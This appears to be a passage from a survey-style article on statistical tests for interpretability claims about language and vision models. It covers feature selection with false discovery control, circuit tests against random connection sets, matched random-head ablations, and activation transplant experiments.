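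The difference also affects which features a researcher would choose. In every combination of model and task, sets of up to ten features selected by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation. The gradient-selected sets also had a larger average effect than the sets from the corrected importance tests in three of the four models, but a smaller one in Gemma 2 2B.

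Researchers can apply false discovery control directly to causal tests. Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, ablates each feature, measures the change and corrects across all features with a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that works however the features depend on each other. The method also lets researchers stop collecting data at any point without raising the error rate. It controls false discoveries about whether ablating a feature has an effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that such an effect supports a claim about the intervention, but that explaining what the unmodified model does takes further evidence.

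### Features as hypotheses about data

Researchers who use features to study a collection of texts, rather than the model, often need only an association. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on text embeddings and select the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model then describes each selected feature, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked", and the description becomes a hypothesis about what attracts clicks. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many significant findings as earlier methods.

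As with neuron labels, testing the descriptions on new texts keeps the first search from inflating the results. It also leaves far fewer tests to correct for, perhaps 20 instead of several thousand. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that a feature must predict the outcome beyond what other known variables already explain.

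Randomized trials support causal conclusions about the treatment, not the model. If people randomly assigned to read a certain text then write different things, the text caused the difference, and the features only measure it. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) identifies two difficulties in searching for such effects, the number of tests and entanglement. Entanglement arises because a treatment that changes one concept can also shift features that partly overlap with it. The paper's procedure, Neural Effect Search, looks for effects one at a time and groups the data by the effects already found.

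Carlson tests all the features at once and limits the probability of k or more false findings to 5%. To set the score threshold, a program multiplies each participant's deviation from the average by a random number and recomputes the scores of all features, and it repeats this many times. Each participant's number is the same for every feature, which preserves the correlations between features. The program records the kth-highest score each time and uses the 95th percentile of these as the threshold. With k = 1, this resembles the comparison with the highest null score per network in the previous section. With k = 5, the threshold is lower, so more features pass it.

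Carlson applied this to published experiments in which participants answered open-ended questions. In the first, some participants read an expert's account that blamed inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic. In the second, they read a news article about inflation. In the third, they saw a tweet that did or did not suggest its author had read an article before joining a campaign.

| Experiment | Participants | Features tested | Findings with k = 1 | Findings with k = 5 | Largest false share with k = 5, at 95% confidence |
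|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 4 of 162 (2%) |
| News article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Tweet | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 4 of 15 (27%) |

In the first experiment, a Bonferroni correction gave 97 findings, not many fewer than the 106 with k = 1.

Readers often expect a false discovery rate to limit the errors in a single list, as the statement in the last column does. This statement holds only for large samples and small k, so Carlson recommends placebo tests, which randomly assign participants to imaginary treatments so that every finding is false. In the tweet experiment, k could exceed 1,700 before these tests produced more findings than they should.

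The counts are of features, and several features can reflect a single change in what people wrote. Many of the 162 findings concern demand, spending or recovery from the pandemic, as expected from the expert account, so there are fewer than 162 separate effects.

The descriptions need a separate check. Carlson had a language model use each description to judge whether the feature was active in held-out responses, and called a finding well interpreted if more than 75% of the judgments were correct. That cut-off is the median score in Paulo and colleagues' study, where each feature was active in about half of the test texts. Carlson's held-out responses keep their natural proportions of active and inactive cases, so a judge that always answers "no" would pass for any feature active in fewer than 25% of them. Carlson also defines precision and recall for the descriptions, which would reveal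 this failure, but uses accuracy in the applications.

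## Circuits tested against random sets of components

Most behaviors depend on several components working together, so researchers also label sets of components, or of connections between components, as responsible for a behavior. Such a set is called a circuit. A connection exists wherever one attention head or MLP block uses the output of an earlier one. To check whether the label is accurate, a researcher can compare the circuit with the full model, with random sets of the same size, or with the same circuit on different inputs.

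### How a threshold sets the size of a circuit

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the ACDC algorithm, which starts with all the model's connections and tries to remove them one at a time. To remove a connection, ACDC replaces its signal with the signal from a corrupted text. In the copying task, the corrupted text has random words where the repeated words should be. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, the connection stays removed.

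A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. The researchers tried 11 thresholds and chose one for each Pythia model. Using the next higher or lower threshold changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so the choice of threshold partly determines which connections count as part of the circuit.

Small losses also add up. For Pythia-70M, the threshold was 0.0016 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. The finished circuit differed from the model by 0.24 because ACDC had removed about 890 of the 1,324 connections. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC kept about 2,100 of 80,581 connections (2.6%).

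### Six published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits that earlier researchers had described. Two came from transformers that the program Tracr had compiled from simple code, so the true circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit is in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit, which fills in the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, is in a four-layer model. The last two are in GPT-2 small. One picks "Mary" as the person to whom John gives a drink, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

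Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence tests whether the circuit preserves the behavior. On random inputs, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often, which here means between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence tests whether the behavior is located in the circuit. Once the circuit is gone, a shuffling test should find no relationship between the scores of the remaining network and those of the full model.
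- Minimality tests whether every connection is needed. The researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not reliably have more effect than 90% of these removals, after a Bonferroni correction.

| Circuit | Connections | Inputs on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
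|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | 5 and 11 | Same scores | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | 6 | 3% | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | 24 | 10% | Failed | Failed | Unclear |
| Greater-than | 235 | 7% | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Name of the recipient | 963 | 24% | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The paper's main text lists the docstring circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the random ones.

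The equivalence test can be too strict because it does not account for the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the full model's. A circuit that always scored 1% below the full model would never beat it, so it would fail as clearly as a circuit that could not do the task at all. The independence test is easier to pass on a small dataset, because a circuit passes if the test finds no relationship. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.67 on data from 40 texts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real relationship.

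Two more flexible tests use random circuits as the reference. The researchers built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They drew 100 for each comparison and required the published circuit to imitate the model significantly more closely than 90% of random circuits, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100. The two GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, while the induction and docstring circuits beat those containing 30%.

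These percentages do not rank the four circuits by quality. A random circuit that happens to contain the published one should do as well. If every connection had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all six induction connections 53% of the time, but it would practically never contain all 235 greater-than connections. A large published circuit can therefore beat even larger random circuits, even if some of its connections are useless. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit could be removed with little loss.

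A circuit can fail all three ideal tests and still be far better than random. With enough data, the ideal tests reject a circuit for small flaws, such as a few unnecessary connections or a slightly lower score. A comparison with random circuits only requires the circuit to do much better than an arbitrary set of connections.

The second flexible test measured the damage from removing a circuit. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage. In GPT-2, removing either circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This odd result appeared only when the removed signals were replaced with signals from an altered text, not with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage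 alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

### The 75 copying circuits in Pythia

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests a different kind of label, one that ties a circuit to a type of input. It uses the copying task and the four bands of word frequency described earlier. In four of the conditions, all the words in a text come from a single band, and the researchers matched word lengths across the bands. A fifth condition draws on all four bands in proportion to word frequency. The researchers extracted three circuits for each combination of five models and five conditions, which gave them 75 circuits.

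Every circuit did better than all 100 random sets with the same number of connections. Without the circuit, the model got at most one of 225 test texts right. But these random sets are easier to beat than those of Shi and colleagues, because they consist of single connections drawn from anywhere in the model instead of complete paths. If a random set keeps 4% of connections, as the circuits in Pythia-410M do, a given path of three connections stays intact in about one of 16,000 draws. Circuits from a second algorithm, which ranks connections by estimated importance, are a harder comparison. In the larger models, its circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%.

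The circuits also seemed to specialize by word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. On this evidence alone, a researcher could reasonably label one of them a "low-frequency circuit".

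Some apparent specialization would arise by chance. Suppose several connections can substitute for each other, and ACDC keeps each one 20% of the time, regardless of the words. If ACDC extracts one circuit for each of the five conditions, each such connection has a 67% chance of appearing in at least one circuit and a 41% chance of appearing in exactly one. About 61% of these connections that appear in any circuit would look specific to one condition.

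Repeated extraction gave a similar result. Some 87% to 93% of the connections that appeared specific to one condition turned up in only one of the three extractions, and about 1% turned up in all three. Among connections common to all five conditions, 57% to 82% turned up in all three.

The study then tested whether the "specific" connections help mainly with the condition they came from. It started from the core that all five conditions share, added the specific connections from one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition the connections came from. If the connections were specialized, transfer efficiency would be far below 100%.

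| Model | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency | Gain from equally many random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% | 0.014 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% | 0.028 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% | 0.010 |

The added connections matter, since random ones contribute almost nothing (last column), but they also matter for other words (third column). Running only the random control would have strongly supported a "low-frequency" label that the transfer test contradicts.

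However, the table probably covers all connections outside the shared core, including those that two, three or four conditions share, rather than only the strictly specific ones. The gains on a circuit's own condition equal the whole difference between the core and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone gets 12% of answers right and the full circuit gets 88%. The paper reports elsewhere that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing, and that connections found in at least three of the five conditions close 99% or more of the gap in the four larger models. The high transfer efficiency is therefore good evidence about whole circuits, which in Pythia-1.4B averaged 88% on their own condition and 86% on the others, but weaker evidence about individual connections.

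One result favors the label. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, because the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. When they repeated the work on a grammar task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

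A small advantage (0.016 to 0.029) also remains in the table on the circuit's own condition. The paper attributes it to the use of signals from corrupted texts, because the advantage was not significant when average signals replaced them. But in the three largest models, the advantage was bigger with average signals (0.05 to 0.07), so the lack of significance may only reflect noisier measurements. The advantage nearly disappeared when zeros were used as replacements, but those three models could then hardly copy.

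Many studies would miss these differences because they test a circuit by component, leaving all of a head's outgoing connections intact if the head has even one connection in the circuit. This method raises the accuracy of the shared core in Pythia-1.4B by 85 percentage points, which makes an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

The label "low-frequency circuit" accurately describes the texts that ACDC used to find the circuit, but it is mostly wrong about what the circuit does, because the same circuit also copies common words.

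### Ablation against matched random heads

Circuits can also consist of whole attention heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated the heads that passed its induction cut-off in three models, and compared the results with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. It measured the share of 2,000 random-token texts in which the model correctly repeated a token.

| Model | Heads ablated | No ablation | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
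|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Ablating the induction heads removed nearly all of each model's accuracy, but that accuracy was already low. OLMo 1B was correct on only 20 of the 2,000 texts before the ablation and on one afterward. In OLMoE, ablating only the random heads removed 73% of the accuracy. According to the paper, this happened because the layers they came from contain many other heads that contribute to induction. If the cut-off misses such heads, they can end up in the control set and make the selected heads look less special than they are.

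Each figure in the last column comes from a single random draw, which is too few given how much the results vary. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the control eight more times for a larger selection of heads, including 11 in Pythia-1B. Accuracy in that model ranged from 0.65% to 28.30% across the new draws, compared with 36.05% in the original draw. Ablating random heads could therefore destroy most of the model's ability or improve it several times over, and the researchers could not find out why.

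*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used more draws. CLIP models match images with text, and they may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" on it. To find "lexical heads", which respond to writing in images, Liu and colleagues trained sparse features on each head's output and checked how similar the images that activate each feature are. Features for objects tend to respond to similar images, while features for writing respond to unrelated images that all contain text.

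A head was labeled "lexical" if its average similarity was more than one standard deviation below its layer's average. Like a percentile, this cut-off largely fixes in advance the share of heads that get the label. If a layer's scores were normally distributed, about 16% of its heads would be labeled "lexical" even if none responded to writing.

The researchers then stopped these heads from attending to the image. Across five CLIP models, accuracy on pictures with misleading words rose by 12.8 to 23.3 percentage points. As a comparison, they did this to 20 random sets of heads per model, each the same size as the selected set and drawn from the same group of late layers. The average effect of the random sets ranged across models from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. In every model, blocking the selected heads raised accuracy more than blocking any of the 20 random sets, though by only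 0.2 points in the largest model. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The result was different in Gemma 3 12B, a larger model that answers questions about images. Liu and colleagues set the outputs of selected heads in its image encoder to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing one random set with the same number of heads in each layer. Each row of this table covers 3,166 questions about pictures with misleading text.

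| Questions | No ablation | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50.69% | 51.67% | 51.83% |
| Medium | 48.61% | 49.65% | 49.62% |
| Hard | 46.65% | 46.90% | 46.02% |

On the easy and medium questions, the two sets of heads differed by at most five correct answers. On the hard questions, the selected heads led by 28 correct answers, with a p-value of 0.03. This p-value would not pass a Bonferroni correction for three sets of questions, which requires 0.017. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their selection beats random heads in models of this kind.

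Without the random control, the gain of about one point on the first two sets would have looked like a successful test of the "lexical" label. Since a random set of heads produced the same gain, the gain is not evidence of which heads respond to text. The matching result also does not show that the selected heads are unrelated to text, because a single random set might include some heads that respond to it.

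### Importance and the name of a role

A matched random control tests only the hypothesis that the selected heads matter no more than comparable heads. Rejecting it shows that the selected heads are unusually important for the task. A name such as "induction" or "lexical" is also a claim about what the heads do, and many incorrect names are compatible with the same ablation result.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also reports that ablating eight or nine previous-token heads in each of the three models reduced accuracy on the induction task to between 0% and 0.3%. In Pythia-1B, none of these heads was among the induction heads. Induction heads need the output of previous-token heads, so removing either group stops the copying. From ablation alone, a researcher could give the "induction" label to either group, but their attention patterns distinguish them.

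A group can also pass the control when some of its members have the wrong label. In a model with 124 million parameters, the study ablated the six heads that ranked highest on a measure of how much a head's output varies with the text. Accuracy on the induction task fell from 16.1% to 0.85%, whereas ablating matched random heads lowered it to 10.6%. Three of the six were previous-token heads, and ablating any one of them alone lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The other three were induction heads and accounted for most of the effect.

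Testing whether a name fits requires changing the thing it refers to. Liu and colleagues did this for a second score, which measures how strongly each head's features depend on the part of the image with text. When they replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads hardly changed in the smallest CLIP model (rank correlation 0.98) and changed more in a larger one (0.79). The heads therefore respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms words.

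The label "writing" may be too specific for the smallest model. A ranking based on plain or blank borders in place of text predicted which heads mattered in the ablation (correlation of about 0.55) about as well as one based on real words (about 0.57). Some of the model's "lexical" heads may simply respond to borders. In the larger model, the ranking became much less accurate without writing, so the label fits better there. Comparing the ablation with ablations of random heads would not have revealed this difference, because the selected heads beat the random sets in both models.

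### Transplanting a head's output

Some labels imply that an attention head carries a particular computation. If a head's activation specifies addition, copying it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) ran this test on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

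Before the transplant, a head had to meet three weaker standards:

- Necessity requires that ablating the head harm one kind of prompt more than the others.
- Decodability requires that a probe be able to read the type of task from the head's activation.
- Repair requires that restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt undo the damage from ablation.

Heads for adding and subtracting times in Qwen2.5-7B did well on all three. Ablating the five selected heads divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5 on average, while the largest effect on any other kind of prompt was a factor of 1.6. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it only over the answer repaired 6%, so the head has its effect before the model begins to answer.

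Quirke then copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which made the answer to the addition problem about 3.4 times as likely. This does not show that the head carries "addition", because copying an activation from a prompt with the same operation as the target had a larger effect, a factor of about 3.8. The copied activation carried general information about the source prompt, including its format and likely answers, but did not switch the operation.

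None of the heads tested this way passed. Transplanting some heads had almost no effect, transplanting others made the source answer less likely, and for the rest the controls moved the answer about as much as the transplant did. Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's activations that clearly separated addition from subtraction inside longer problems such as (a + b) × c. Adding it to the activations never produced the answer for the other operation, in 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and 32 to switch subtraction to addition. With 32 attempts each way, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

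A random control would not have caught the mistake in the time example, because it would compare the head with arbitrary heads, and this head is more important than most. The useful control was a transplant that kept the operation the same. If the label "addition" were right, such a transplant should have less effect.

The failed transplants do not rule out a head that carries an operation. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and a computation could be spread over several heads or held in MLP blocks. The method worked in some conditions. Inserting a known task direction into a prompt that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny model to add and subtract. In one, an inserted direction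 switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random direction. The other two copies did not store the operation in a form compact enough to test.
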